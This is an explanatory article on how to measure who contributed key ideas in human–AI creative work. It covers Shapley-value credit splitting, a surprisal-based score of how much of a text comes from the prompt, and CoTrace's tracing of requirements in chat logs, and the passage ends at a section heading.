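# Measuring who contributed the key ideas in human–AI creative collaboration

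## What it means to contribute an idea

In human–AI creative collaboration, a person and an AI model make something together, such as a story, an invention or a mathematical proof. The finished work rarely shows whose ideas it is based on, so it is often hard to tell who contributed what.

Suppose two students, Ruth and Daniel, each write an essay with a chatbot. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) open *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, their study of such conversations, with a similar pair. Ruth types every word of her essay, but the chatbot proposed the thesis and rearranged the main paragraphs. Daniel dictates the thesis, the order of the argument and every constraint across a hundred messages, and the chatbot writes all the text. A teacher who counts typed words would give Ruth full credit and Daniel none, while one who asks where the thesis came from would do roughly the reverse. As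 Kim and colleagues point out, the teacher cannot tell the two cases apart, and the students may not be able to either.

A contribution of any length is a key idea if the result would not exist or would be substantially different without it. For example, the thesis of a ten-page essay is a key idea, though it may take up only one sentence.

### The stages at which a contribution can occur

Creative work involves choosing a problem, proposing ideas for solving it, selecting among the proposals, executing the chosen one and checking the outcome. A person and a model can divide these stages in any way, and can also share a single stage. Ruth's chatbot proposed ideas, and Ruth selected one and executed it. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) separate proposing, establishing and interpreting a mathematical result, and they expect individual mathematicians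 to specialise in only some of these. A key idea can enter at any stage, such as when someone chooses a question that nobody had thought to ask or recognises the single good proposal among forty.

People who make things with AI draw similar distinctions without being given a theory. In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) had 20 people edit photographs in two ways. In one, participants decided what to change and typed an instruction. In the other, a tool called Roop suggested changes, which they could accept, reject or redirect. When asked what made a contribution theirs, participants mentioned originating an idea, directing a change, and selecting or refining what the AI produced. Eleven of them also separated deciding on a change from deciding how it looked. One had asked for zombies but had no particular kind in mind. Another chose yellow boots for a figure because the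 AI had just generated a yellow dress, but still considered the boots their own decision.

Fourteen of the 20 participants rated their own creative role lower when the tool made suggestions, and the median rating fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale. The images and goals differed between the two tasks, so the suggestions may not account for the whole drop. But the drop fits the idea that people give particular weight to the proposing stage.

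### Provenance, counterfactual contribution and responsibility

A claim that a chatbot contributed 60 per cent of an essay could be about who introduced the material, what would have happened without the chatbot, or who is responsible if the essay is wrong.

Provenance is the record of where each part of a work came from and who introduced it. A complete chat log would settle the provenance of Ruth's thesis, and researchers have built methods that trace each requirement in a conversation to whoever set it. But a log lists actions, and people disagree about how much an action should count. For each region of the image, Roop recorded the user's chat messages, previews, requests for similar options, rejections and acceptances, and added them up with equal weight. Two participants studied by Sahni and colleagues put in similar effort but judged their contributions differently. One went back and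 forth with the tool over the look of a road, gave up and accepted its version, and credited the road mainly to the AI. The other repeatedly redirected the tool over a street and felt they had done "the heavy lifting".

Counterfactual contribution is the difference between the actual result and what the result would have been without a particular contributor. If Ruth would have reached the same thesis after another hour of reading, the chatbot's counterfactual contribution is an hour saved, even though the thesis clearly came from the chatbot. Logs record only what happened, so they don't show what Ruth would have done without the chatbot.

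Responsibility concerns who must defend the work and correct it. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, gives the example of a scientist reviewing a colleague's paper. The reviewer may take an objection from a model, assess it independently, agree with it and be able to defend it, or may paste one in without being able to evaluate it. The two logs could look identical, but in the second case no one has taken ownership of the judgment. Klowden and Tao ask who is responsible for errors and who gets credit for insights when AI works on a problem, and note that these may be different parties.

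*Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise designed for a research workshop. Groups receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of every interaction with AI agents. They must work out who had the original idea for the central framing, and who should be held accountable if the central claim proves wrong. The organisers predicted that the log would not definitively answer either question, because when people develop an idea in dialogue with a model, nobody may ever have established whose it was, which would leave the log with no answer to record.

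### A worked example: the Shapley value

The counterfactual question is the easiest of the three to answer with arithmetic. Suppose a result is worth 20 when the human works alone, 30 when the model works alone and 100 when they work together. Without the human, the value falls from 100 to 30, so the human's counterfactual contribution is 70. Without the model, it falls to 20, so the model's is 80. These contributions add up to 150, more than the 100 the result is worth.

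The excess comes from counting part of the output twice. Working apart, the two produce 20 + 30 = 50. The other 50 exists only because they worked together, so it is lost if either one leaves.

In extreme cases, each party can be responsible for the entire benefit of a collaboration. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes an AI system's value on its own from what it adds to a person's existing knowledge, and gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. One positive verdict raises the probability of disease to only about 6.5 per cent, but two raise it to about 83 per cent if the errors are independent. If doctors treat only when disease is more likely than not, treatment requires both positive verdicts, so the whole benefit is lost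 if either is missing.

Counterfactual contributions can also add up to less than the value of what was produced. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If either had not invented it, the other still would have, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero even though calculus is one of the great achievements of mathematics.

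The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoids both problems. Let the parties join one at a time, note how much each adds on joining, and average over every possible order. With two parties there are two orders:

| Order of joining | Human adds | Model adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then model | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Model, then human | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 45 | 55 | 100 |

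With two parties, the shortcut is to give each what it would have produced alone plus half of the joint surplus, here 20 + 25 and 30 + 25. Newton and Leibniz, who developed calculus independently, would each get half the credit for it. With three parties, the average is over six orders, and with n parties, over n! orders.

The attraction of the method lies in its uniqueness. As *Compositional RL* (2026) sets out, it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

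- the shares add up to the value of the whole;
- interchangeable parties receive equal shares;
- a party that never changes any outcome receives nothing;
- when two problems are combined into one, each party's shares in them add up.

### Why joint work has no single natural split

The 45 and 55 are partly a matter of convention. The rule divides the surplus of 50 equally because the conditions require equal treatment, but nothing in the example shows that half belongs to the human and half to the model. Other divisions are also consistent with the numbers. Dividing the result in proportion to what each produces alone gives 40 and 60, and scaling the counterfactual contributions of 70 and 80 down to a total of 100 gives about 47 and 53.

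In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the biologist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, as genes and environment do, it is impossible in principle to divide the result between them. He imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can fairly compare their contributions by counting bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Proposing a thesis and writing it up are much more like the second case.

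Five philosophers reached a similar conclusion about their own co-authorship in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025). They describe an author A who had the guiding idea and did almost no other work, an author B who put in most of the hours, on references and tidying that somebody else could have done, and an author C who wrote most of the words. A contributed most if the measure is whose absence would have mattered most, B if it is time spent, and C if it is the amount of text written. They think there is no sensible answer to the question of which measure gives the true degree of contribution.

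Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) disagree in *Degrees of Token Causality*. Citing a large psychological literature, they reply that people do think about particular causes in degrees, and that these degrees give scientists useful information. Baron and colleagues suspect that some of the graded answers in experiments reflect how sure people are that something was a cause at all. For giving credit, the two sides are closer than they seem. Baron and colleagues accept comparisons of who contributed more time or more words, but they reject the idea of one overall quantity behind all such comparisons. Evidence that people grade causes does not by itself provide a common scale.

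The answer also depends on whom one counts as a contributor. If "the human" in the worked example were really two people who achieve nothing unless both take part, averaging over the six orders would give the model about 47 instead of 55, and the two people about 27 each, even though the work is the same. Sempere found a larger shift in an invented vaccination campaign, where a charity's share fell from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 once he counted the government as ten necessary agencies. With AI models, the list of candidates is very long. Klowden and Tao mention the hundreds or thousands of "hidden" contributors whose work went into the training data.

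Calculating the Shapley value requires the results of each party working alone and of the two together, and people seldom have all three. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments that reported all of them. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met this and their other criteria. Only about 10 per cent of the measured effects concerned creating something rather than choosing among given options. When all three results are available, the calculation is easy. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Removing the person lowers accuracy by 17 points, and removing the AI lowers it by 9. These drops add up to only 26 of the 90 points, because either could do most of the job alone. If accuracy with neither is taken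 as zero, the Shapley shares are 49 points for the person and 41 for the AI.

More recently, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5 per cent right. Two older language models, GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, got 71 and 39 per cent alone. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by an estimated 16. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone. A joint surplus can therefore be real and measurable, at least when the questions have known answers and researchers can put them to a person and a model separately.

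An essay or an invention is different. Ruth cannot write her essay again as if she had never seen the chatbot's thesis. Running the model alone is also awkward, because somebody usually has to write the first prompt, and that person may already have chosen the problem.

### Who needs an answer, and two ways of getting it wrong

Teachers mostly want to know what a student could do without the chatbot. Employers want to know the same about their staff, and also who will take responsibility for the work. They may have trouble finding out. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms in which journalists were reluctant to discuss their use of AI with colleagues, for fear of seeming lazy or careless. Patent offices ask who conceived an invention, and copyright offices ask which parts of a work a person made, so both care largely about provenance. Journals need someone to take responsibility for errors.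 Researchers who estimate what a model can do from work it did with people face the hardest version of the counterfactual question, because they must work out what the model would have done without those people.

All of them can err in two directions. Overcrediting the model means ascribing to it ideas that came from its user, from earlier literature or from other people. A teacher who runs Daniel's essay through an AI-text detector and concludes that the chatbot did the thinking overcredits the model. Undercrediting the model means ascribing to people ideas that the model supplied or could have supplied without them. The teacher who praises Ruth for her original thesis makes this mistake. Even a perfect record of where each idea came from cannot rule out undercrediting, because a person may have introduced an idea that the model would have reached unaided.

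Some evidence suggests that people tend to give AI too little credit. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) gave 155 knowledge workers written scenarios in which a partner helped with a text at work. The partner was a colleague for some participants and an AI system for others. Participants consistently gave the AI less credit for equivalent contributions. However, they were judging imagined cases, and authorship credit mixes the three questions. Some participants may have given the AI less credit because it can't be called on to defend a paragraph, as a colleague can.

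## How much of a text can be traced to the prompt

When a model writes a text from a prompt, some of the content comes from the prompt and the rest from the model. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, estimate the prompt's share by calculating how much easier the text is to predict with the prompt than without it.

### How the score works

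A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "the cat sat on the", for example, "mat" gets a high probability and "senator" a low one. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. The surprisal of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

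Let x be the person's input and y the finished text. Xie and colleagues calculate the surprisal of y first without the input and then with it:

I(y) = −log p(y)

I(y|x) = −log p(y|x)

The human contribution is the fraction of the surprisal that the input removes:

human contribution = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

Suppose a text has a surprisal of 400 bits without the prompt and 300 bits with it. The prompt accounts for 100 of the 400 bits, so the human contribution is 25 per cent. If a user pastes in a finished paragraph and asks for an exact copy, the surprisal falls almost to zero and the score is close to 100 per cent.

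Xie and colleagues call the numerator the mutual information between input and text. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* explains that, in current usage, mutual information is an average over all possible pairs, and the value for a single pair is called pointwise mutual information. This value is negative if the prompt makes the text harder to predict.

The team argues for measuring information because disputes about AI-assisted work lack a common scale. They think the extremes are fairly clear. Someone who uses a model to polish a document is still its author, while a short prompt that yields a long text reflects little of the user's "intellectual conception". Many cases in between are unclear, and information content gives one scale for all of them, whether the text is a poem or a patent abstract.

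### Tests on constructed texts and real conversations

Nobody knows the true human share of a text, so Xie and colleagues constructed texts that could clearly be ranked by it. They took 2,000 each of news articles, scientific paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. From each item they prepared inputs that contained progressively less of the original, starting with the full text and a request to polish it, followed by a summary, the title and, except for poems, a subject of about four words. Llama-3, Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote new texts from these inputs. Because commercial chatbots often do not provide their output probabilities, the team used Llama-3 and Mixtral to score the texts from all six models.

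As expected, scores were highest when the model polished an existing text, lower when it worked from a summary and lowest when it had only a subject. This order held even when one model scored another's text. In the first version of *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), the averages for Llama-3 were 85 per cent for polished news articles, 56 per cent for those written from a summary and 31 per cent for those written from only a subject. Paper abstracts written from a summary averaged 85 per cent. The higher score makes sense because the summaries were about half as long as the abstracts, but only about 15 per cent as long as the news articles.

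Thirty-one per cent is still a lot for four words. This may be partly because the prompts also specified a news article, a word limit and the first word. These instructions make an article more predictable than it would be with no prompt, although they contain none of the user's ideas about the subject.

As expected, the score fell when the model wrote longer texts from the same title and when it ran at a higher temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random. Asking for a formal, informal or vivid style made little difference.

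Three annotators then compared 1,500 pairs of Llama-3 texts, alongside their inputs, and decided which text in each pair contained more human contribution. The majority's choice matched the score in 95.93 per cent of cases. To avoid ambiguous comparisons, the team had included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. Most of the disagreements were at gaps below 0.2, so this filter probably removed many pairs on which the annotators and the score would have disagreed, and agreement on randomly chosen pairs would probably be lower. The comparison also tests only the ranking. Annotators can agree that a polished article contains more human work than one written from a summary without confirming that 85 and 56 per cent are the right numbers.

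Xie and colleagues also tried to inflate the score with two extra instructions, "Always choose words you rarely use" and "Mimic human writing", but neither had much effect. These are mild attacks because they add no content to the prompt, and the team warns that people may find more effective ones.

For real conversations, they used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They scored 2,000 requests for help with writing and 500 requests to edit or rewrite something. As expected, the editing and rewriting requests generally scored higher. In one example, a user asked ChatGPT to retell in the second person a story about a gifted translator who wins a scholarship to a college for monster girls, and the score was 92.86 per cent. Another user asked for a 50-word description, in simple English, of a fantasy animal that is half elephant and half mouse, and the score was 16.14 per cent.

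The second result shows the difference between contributing information and contributing a key idea. The user thought of combining an elephant and a mouse, and the description would not exist without that idea. ChatGPT added fuzzy ears and a long trunk, which follow almost directly from the request.

### Why a short idea scores low

A low score for a short idea is not an accident of this example. The definition implies a ceiling, which Xie and colleagues do not derive but which follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Assume that all the probabilities come from a single joint distribution over inputs and texts. The probability of getting both x and y is p(x) · p(y|x). This cannot exceed the probability of getting y at all:

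p(x) · p(y|x) ≤ p(y)

Taking negative logarithms turns the inequality round:

I(x) + I(y|x) ≥ I(y)

Subtracting I(y|x) from both sides gives the ceiling on the numerator:

I(y) − I(y|x) ≤ I(x) = −log p(x)

An input cannot remove more surprisal from a text than the input itself contains. Suppose a user's idea has a surprisal of 40 bits, which means the model had about one chance in a trillion of producing it unprompted, and the finished text has a surprisal of 800 bits. However decisive the idea was, the human contribution is at most 40/800, or 5 per cent, because the model could have produced the same idea by chance, with a surprisal of 40 bits, and then written the same text.

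If the user asks for a longer version and the surprisal of the text doubles to 1,600 bits, the ceiling falls to 2.5 per cent, even though the idea is the same. An unimportant detail with a surprisal of 40 bits, such as an arbitrary string of digits, has the same ceiling as the key idea. The score therefore tends to overstate the model's contribution when a person contributes a short key idea.

Language models meet the assumption of a single joint distribution only approximately. In theory, a text has the same surprisal whether a model predicts its tokens forwards, backwards or in any other fixed order. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, trained 27 versions of the early language model GPT-2 on neuroscience papers in different orders. Forward and backward models gave similar but systematically different values, and models trained on shuffled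 tokens differed much more. *CONTESTS* (2024) also reports inconsistent joint probabilities in every model examined. Actual scores can therefore exceed the ceiling, so the 5 per cent is only a guide.

The same problem appears within a text. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) points out that a text's score is an average of its parts' scores, weighted by their surprisal. If the sentence that states the thesis contains 30 of an essay's 800 bits, it gets less than 4 per cent of the weight. A thesis can also make later sentences more predictable, but the ceiling limits how much credit the user can gain that way.

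If a user asks for forty poems and recognises the one good one, that choice adds nothing to the score, because it doesn't change the prompt. Even if the calculation included the choice, it could add at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits.

Xie and colleagues' method covers only text, and they do not offer its score as a measure of ideas. They say that informational contribution should not be equated with creativity or originality, and that "human contribution" can have other meanings. They also urge caution in copyright, which requires human expression, because a person may add significant creative input by editing, selecting and arranging the model's output. But they treat a short prompt as a sign that little of the conception was human, which is doubtful whenever the prompt contains a key idea.

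The score can also give the user too much credit when the user did not write everything in the prompt. Someone might ask one chatbot for a draft and paste it into another to polish. The polished text would get a high score, because most of its surprisal disappears once the draft is in the prompt. The translator story from WildChat has the same problem, since its score would be 92.86 per cent whether the user wrote the passage or copied it. In a test of such scores, *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* found that the same articles averaged 85 per cent human when the evaluator was given the full prompt and 15 per cent when it was given only what the user had typed.

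A better formula would not remove this error. Suppose a pasted draft is worth 80 points of the score. The user deserves all 80 if they wrote it and none if a model did. An evaluator who has only the transcript must give the same answer in both cases, so even a guess of 40 is off by 40. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* states the general result that if a machine could have written the recorded prompt, any estimate from the transcript alone must, in the worst case, be off by at least half the contribution in question. Someone who treats the high score as proof of the user's contribution may give the model too little credit.

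### Estimating a minimum from the text alone

Often nobody has kept the prompt, or the text went through many rounds of revision. For these cases, Xie and colleagues use the finished text to estimate the minimum human contribution, meaning the least information a person could have supplied for the model still to plausibly produce that text. The maximum is less useful because, they reason, it is always close to 100 per cent, since any text could have come from a user who typed it out in full and asked the model to repeat it.

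An input counts as a plausible source if, given that input, the average surprisal per token stays below a threshold c. To set the threshold, the team took the 2,500 WildChat prompts and had Llama-3 and Mixtral answer each one five times. They then set c for each model at the mean surprisal per token plus one standard deviation, which came to about 0.55 for Llama-3 and 0.42 for Mixtral. For a text of N tokens, the largest plausible value of I(y|x) is N · c, which gives:

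minimum human contribution = (I(y) − N · c) / I(y)

If a text has an average surprisal of 1.1 per token without a prompt, the minimum with Llama-3 is 1 − 0.55/1.1, or 50 per cent. If the average is 0.5, the result is −10 per cent, which Xie and colleagues take to mean that the model could have written the text with little or no human input. Length cancels out, so the estimate depends only on how predictable the text is on average.

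The estimate agreed with the annotators on 92.87 per cent of the same 1,500 pairs. It also worked well as a detector of AI-generated text, scoring a randomly chosen human text higher than a randomly chosen AI text 96 to 99 per cent of the time on four collections of human and AI texts. In a test with several rounds of revision, the estimate generally fell when the model added details and barely changed when it corrected grammar.

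This version is closer to a counterfactual measure, since it concerns what a model could not easily have produced unaided. But it compares the text with one particular model, Llama-3, which is far weaker than current ones. *Value Over Language Model* (2026) also scores a finished text without its prompt, but makes the comparison specific to the writing task.

The estimate is also a poor guide to who supplied the unpredictable material. Ruth, who wrote her own essay around a chatbot's thesis, would probably score high because people write less predictably than models. Daniel, who dictated the thesis and every constraint but left the writing to the chatbot, would probably score lower, even though he contributed more to his thesis than Ruth did to hers.

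### Locating edits, and detecting ideas

Other tools estimate how much of a work a model changed, or where. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) explain why even words are hard to attribute. Each word has one author when a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next. But when a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, the ideas are the person's and the wording is the model's, so no word belongs entirely to either. They therefore trained a detector to estimate how heavily AI edited a text as a whole.

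*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI edited each word and how heavily. Its detector ranks a randomly chosen edited word above an unedited one about 89 per cent of the time. The overall figure for a text is the share of edited words multiplied by the average intensity of the edits. Editing 40 per cent of the words at an intensity of 0.5 therefore gives the same total, 0.2, as completely rewriting 20 per cent. The method cannot mark deleted words, so it misses the contribution of an editor who improves an essay by cutting a bad argument.

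In *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text*, Guo, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT a random number of sentences from each of a set of real computer science abstracts and asked it to write new abstracts from them, producing 55,000 texts. They scored each text with BERTScore recall, which matches every word of the prompt to the word in the text closest in meaning and averages the similarities. They then trained a model to estimate that score from the finished text alone and to mark words that came from the prompt. The model's estimates were within 0.15 of the calculated score for 98.3 per cent of new ChatGPT texts, but for only 69.7 per cent of texts by Claude 3.

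When ten people assessed 55 texts, their judgments agreed only moderately with BERTScore. The rank correlation was 0.52, or 0.64 after Guo and colleagues removed outliers. One possible reason is that BERTScore recall, as Guo and colleagues define it, is the share of the prompt that survives in the text, while the judges marked the share of the text's words that came from a person. If a model uses all of a one-line idea in a longer text, recall could be high even though few of the words came from a person.

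For images, Sahni and colleagues displayed Roop's record of each region as a heat map, with warmer colours for more back-and-forth between user and tool. Regions the user had selected with a brush automatically got the highest value. One participant, who had asked for cement and wreckage in a background, agreed that the map showed where they had acted. But they called it "too simple of a calculation" because the AI had decided what the cement looked like. A more precise map would not have separated the participant's decision to include cement from the AI's decision about its appearance, since both concerned the same part of the image.

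The record was more useful as a reminder. After reviewing it, six participants reconsidered input they had overlooked or the source of an idea. One had marked some buildings as mostly the AI's work, then saw their own earlier requests and decided the buildings were more of a collaboration.

*IdeaLens* (2026), a newer detector, targets ideas instead of wording. In one test, people wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the stories themselves. IdeaLens classified 68 per cent of the results as AI, while Pangram, a detector that tracks wording, flagged only 8 per cent. When AI wrote documents based on human ideas, IdeaLens classified 94.7 per cent as human, compared with 43.8 per cent for Pangram. These results suggest that the source of a text's ideas can be detected even when someone else writes the text. But the human writers may have added their own ideas to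 the AI outlines, and a single label for a whole story cannot separate those from the ideas they were given.

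## Tracing who set the requirements in a conversation

A chat log contains more evidence than a finished text, because a reader can look for where each idea first appeared. Few tools help with this. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) reports that when a user and an AI system shape an intention together, most systems discard the record of which parts came from whom. CoTrace, which Kim and colleagues developed for cases like those of Ruth and Daniel, reconstructs that record from the log. Unlike the information measure, which compares a text with its prompt, CoTrace traces who set the requirements for the text.

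### How CoTrace works

The basic unit is a goal, which consists of an outcome and a set of requirements. The outcome is what the participants want to produce, such as a plan for a day in Manhattan. A requirement is the smallest condition that someone could check with a yes or no, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". Goals can contain other goals, so the plan for the day may include a separate plan for the afternoon.

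The analysis has four steps, and language models do most of the work:

1. A model divides each message into single actions, such as requesting, suggesting or supplying code, and links each action to an outcome. An action has the role of "shaper" if it proposes a goal, idea or requirement, and "executor" if it carries out the work.
2. For each outcome, a model extracts the requirements and their history, meaning which actions created, revised or deleted each one.
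3. A model looks for other actions that influenced each requirement and labels the connection as direct, implicit or absent.
4. The software adds up the influence scores for each speaker and role.

An action is directly connected to a requirement if it deals with the requirement itself, for instance by stating or revising it. It is implicitly connected if it provided context that led someone to state the requirement. CoTrace uses implicit connections to measure indirect influence. Direct connections score 4 or 5 and implicit ones 1 to 3, depending on their strength. Actions in the turn that created the requirement automatically score 5.

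The contribution of speaker p, in role ρ, to requirement r is:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

The sum covers every action a that p performed in that role, and I(a → r) is the action's influence score. Adding the results for all requirements gives the contribution to the outcome.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short story about a lighthouse keeper. The chatbot asks who should tell the story. The user, who had not thought about this, replies that the narrator must be the ship that the light fails to save, and the chatbot writes the story. The choice of narrator is a key idea because almost every sentence would be different without it.

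For this requirement, the user's reply scores 5. The original request might score 1, as weak context, and the chatbot's question 3, as a strong implicit influence. Writing the story fulfils the requirement and scores 5, but as execution. The totals are:

- user, shaping: 1 + 5 = 6
- model, shaping: 3
- model, execution: 5

The chatbot gets a third of the points for shaping (3 of 9), although it never mentioned a ship. A method that counted only direct contributions would give it nothing. Whether a third is fair depends on whether the user would have thought of the ship without the chatbot's question, which can't be determined from the log. If the judging model had given the question a score of 1, for weak influence, the chatbot's share would have been one seventh.

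### What 638 conversations showed

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 English conversations from ShareChat, a public collection of chats with commercial chatbots. Of these, 293 concerned writing, 177 programming, 92 data analysis and 76 planning. Users did most of the shaping, while models did 11–26 per cent of it and 96–99 per cent of the execution, depending on the task.

The models rarely set the overall outcome. Their share of shaping was larger for the smaller goals within it and largest for individual requirements. Kim and colleagues put the models' share "at the macro level" at only about 10 per cent in a version of the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML.

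Models tended to add technical constraints, assumptions about the computing environment and checks for correctness. In programming and data analysis, users rarely stated some of these kinds of requirements. In data analysis, models eventually created more requirements than users did. In writing and planning, the models' requirements mostly resembled those that users set.

To see how indirect influence works, the team sorted 60 requirements by hand, 30 stated by users and 30 by models. Of the users' requirements, 18 followed from something the model had supplied, typically a draft in which the user noticed something missing. Only 3 came from the model offering options or inviting a next step, the closest match to the question about the lighthouse story. Of the models' requirements, 14 developed a broad goal or preference the user had expressed, and 11 followed from a request for advice or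 for something that would run.

A model can therefore earn points for indirect influence by writing a poor draft. For example, a dull opening might lead a user to demand that the story start with the shipwreck. This helps the user in a different way from asking a good question, but CoTrace can give both the same score.

### Why the model's share depends on what is counted

Kim and colleagues also compared the chatbot conversations with logs of people working with AI agents, which can use tools and take several steps without waiting for a reply. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison used the share of requirements that the AI created:

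| Task | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33.11% | 5.33% |
| Data analysis | 47.03% | 5.56% |
| Planning | 37.74% | 18.35% |

The chatbot figures are well above 11–26 per cent because they count each requirement once and assign it to whoever created it. The 11–26 per cent is a share of influence scores for shaping, which also include points for the earlier actions that led to a requirement.

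Suppose a user asks for a program and the chatbot, while writing it, states that the program must run offline. The chatbot created the only requirement, so its share of created requirements is 100 per cent. But if the judging model classifies the chatbot's action as execution, the points for that action do not count as shaping. The user's request prompted the requirement and does count as shaping, so the chatbot's share of shaping is zero. Models often introduce requirements while providing or describing something, so the two measures can differ widely.

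The low figures for agents are surprising, since agents act more independently than chatbots. One possible explanation is that agents make decisions without stating them. CoTrace detects only stated requirements, so it would miss an agent's unstated choice of statistical test.

Simulations partly support this explanation. Kim and colleagues had two language models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play both the assistant and the user. The assistant could use its tools without comment in one version and had to send a message before each use in the other. Across 288 runs, the messaging rule raised the assistant's share of requirements from 24.5 to 42.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues conclude that having to communicate gives an assistant more opportunities to shape the goal. However, some of the increase may come from assistants announcing decisions they would otherwise have made silently.

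The assistant's share also depended on how the simulated user behaved. It rose from 30.65 to 69.64 per cent when the user gave only vague hints. In one session, the user suggested that two navigation problems might be relevant to a literature review, and the assistant turned this into several requirements, including that the review must be a single flowing narrative without subheadings. The assistant's share was 51.47 per cent when the user asked open questions or delegated decisions.

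The 39-point rise under vague instructions probably overstates the effect. The rise was about 32 points in the version with compulsory messages and 18 in the other. Since the overall rise is larger than both, the mix of requirements from the two versions probably changed too.

The number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result (−0.002). Assistants fully carried out 35.3 per cent of their own requirements in the same turn they introduced them. Some of these may have described what the assistant was already doing, rather than set goals that guided the work.

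### Showing people the analysis

In a small study, ten people each used a chatbot to plan a one-day trip for parents visiting a city. After rereading the conversation, they rated their own contribution and the chatbot's on a five-point scale. They then explored CoTrace's analysis of the same conversation and rated both contributions again.

Kim and colleagues report that participants' ratings of their own execution fell by an average of 1.8 points, while their ratings of the chatbot's execution rose by 0.5. The survey described execution as "determining where to go or not to go", which sounds more like making decisions than carrying them out. Individual ratings of the chatbot's goal shaping changed by an average of 1.6 points, but some rose and others fell, so the mean rating fell by only 0.4.

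Nine of the ten said the analysis had shown them something they had not noticed. One agreed with the finished plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions", which gave the paper its title.

The second ratings were not necessarily more accurate than the first, because participants had just seen numerical scores and, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, may have anchored on them. Memory is not a fully reliable standard either, since people make mistakes about whose idea something was.

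Participants also disagreed with parts of the analysis. One used the chatbot's suggestions as a template and chose among them. The tool gave this person no credit for execution, and they objected that it missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items". Another thought the chatbot's offer of summit or rooftop views was too minor to count as an influence.

Two graduate students then role-played as teaching assistants and reviewed two students' chat logs from the same assignment. After using CoTrace, they revised three of their four ratings of how much the students had relied on the chatbot, but neither changed a grade. One gave a student 0 because the chatbot had completed the assignment, while the other left the same student's grade at 100. They broadly agreed about what the student had used the chatbot for, so their disagreement was mainly about how much help is acceptable.

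### How reliable the scores are

One member of the team checked samples from 37 conversations and found that 96.6 per cent of the extracted goals, 92.2 per cent of the requirements and 95.1 per cent of the influence labels were correct. These checks covered only what CoTrace had extracted, so they do not measure how much it missed. Six of the nine errors in the influence labels credited the wrong party. In some cases, CoTrace gave the user the main credit for shaping specific requirements that the model had derived from a broad goal.

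GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, was the judge in most steps. To test the effect of its mistakes, Kim and colleagues introduced random errors into its output. Even with errors in 30 per cent of the labels, the models' share of shaping changed by only 0.7 percentage points. Random errors partly cancel out, but errors that consistently favoured one party would shift the result.

Replacing the judge made a larger difference. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet extracted the requirements, the actions it linked to them overlapped with GPT-5.2's by 70 per cent on average. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was 28 per cent. Llama extracted about 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2 and traced 77 per cent of them to the assistant, compared with 37 per cent for GPT-5.2. The number of requirements therefore depends heavily on how finely the judge divides them.

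The logs are also old by late-2026 standards. They include conversations with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the data did not identify the models behind Grok and Perplexity. The 11–26 per cent applies to those chatbots, and the share for current models could be quite different.

CoTrace covers only goals that are stated explicitly. Its instructions to the judge also exclude advice, one-off decisions and the content of the work itself. If Ruth's chatbot had said that her essay must argue a certain thesis, and she had agreed, the thesis would count as a requirement. But if the chatbot had simply written the same thesis into a draft, CoTrace could treat it as content and credit the chatbot only with execution, so the record of who shaped the essay would omit the chatbot's key idea.

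### Many small requirements and one key idea

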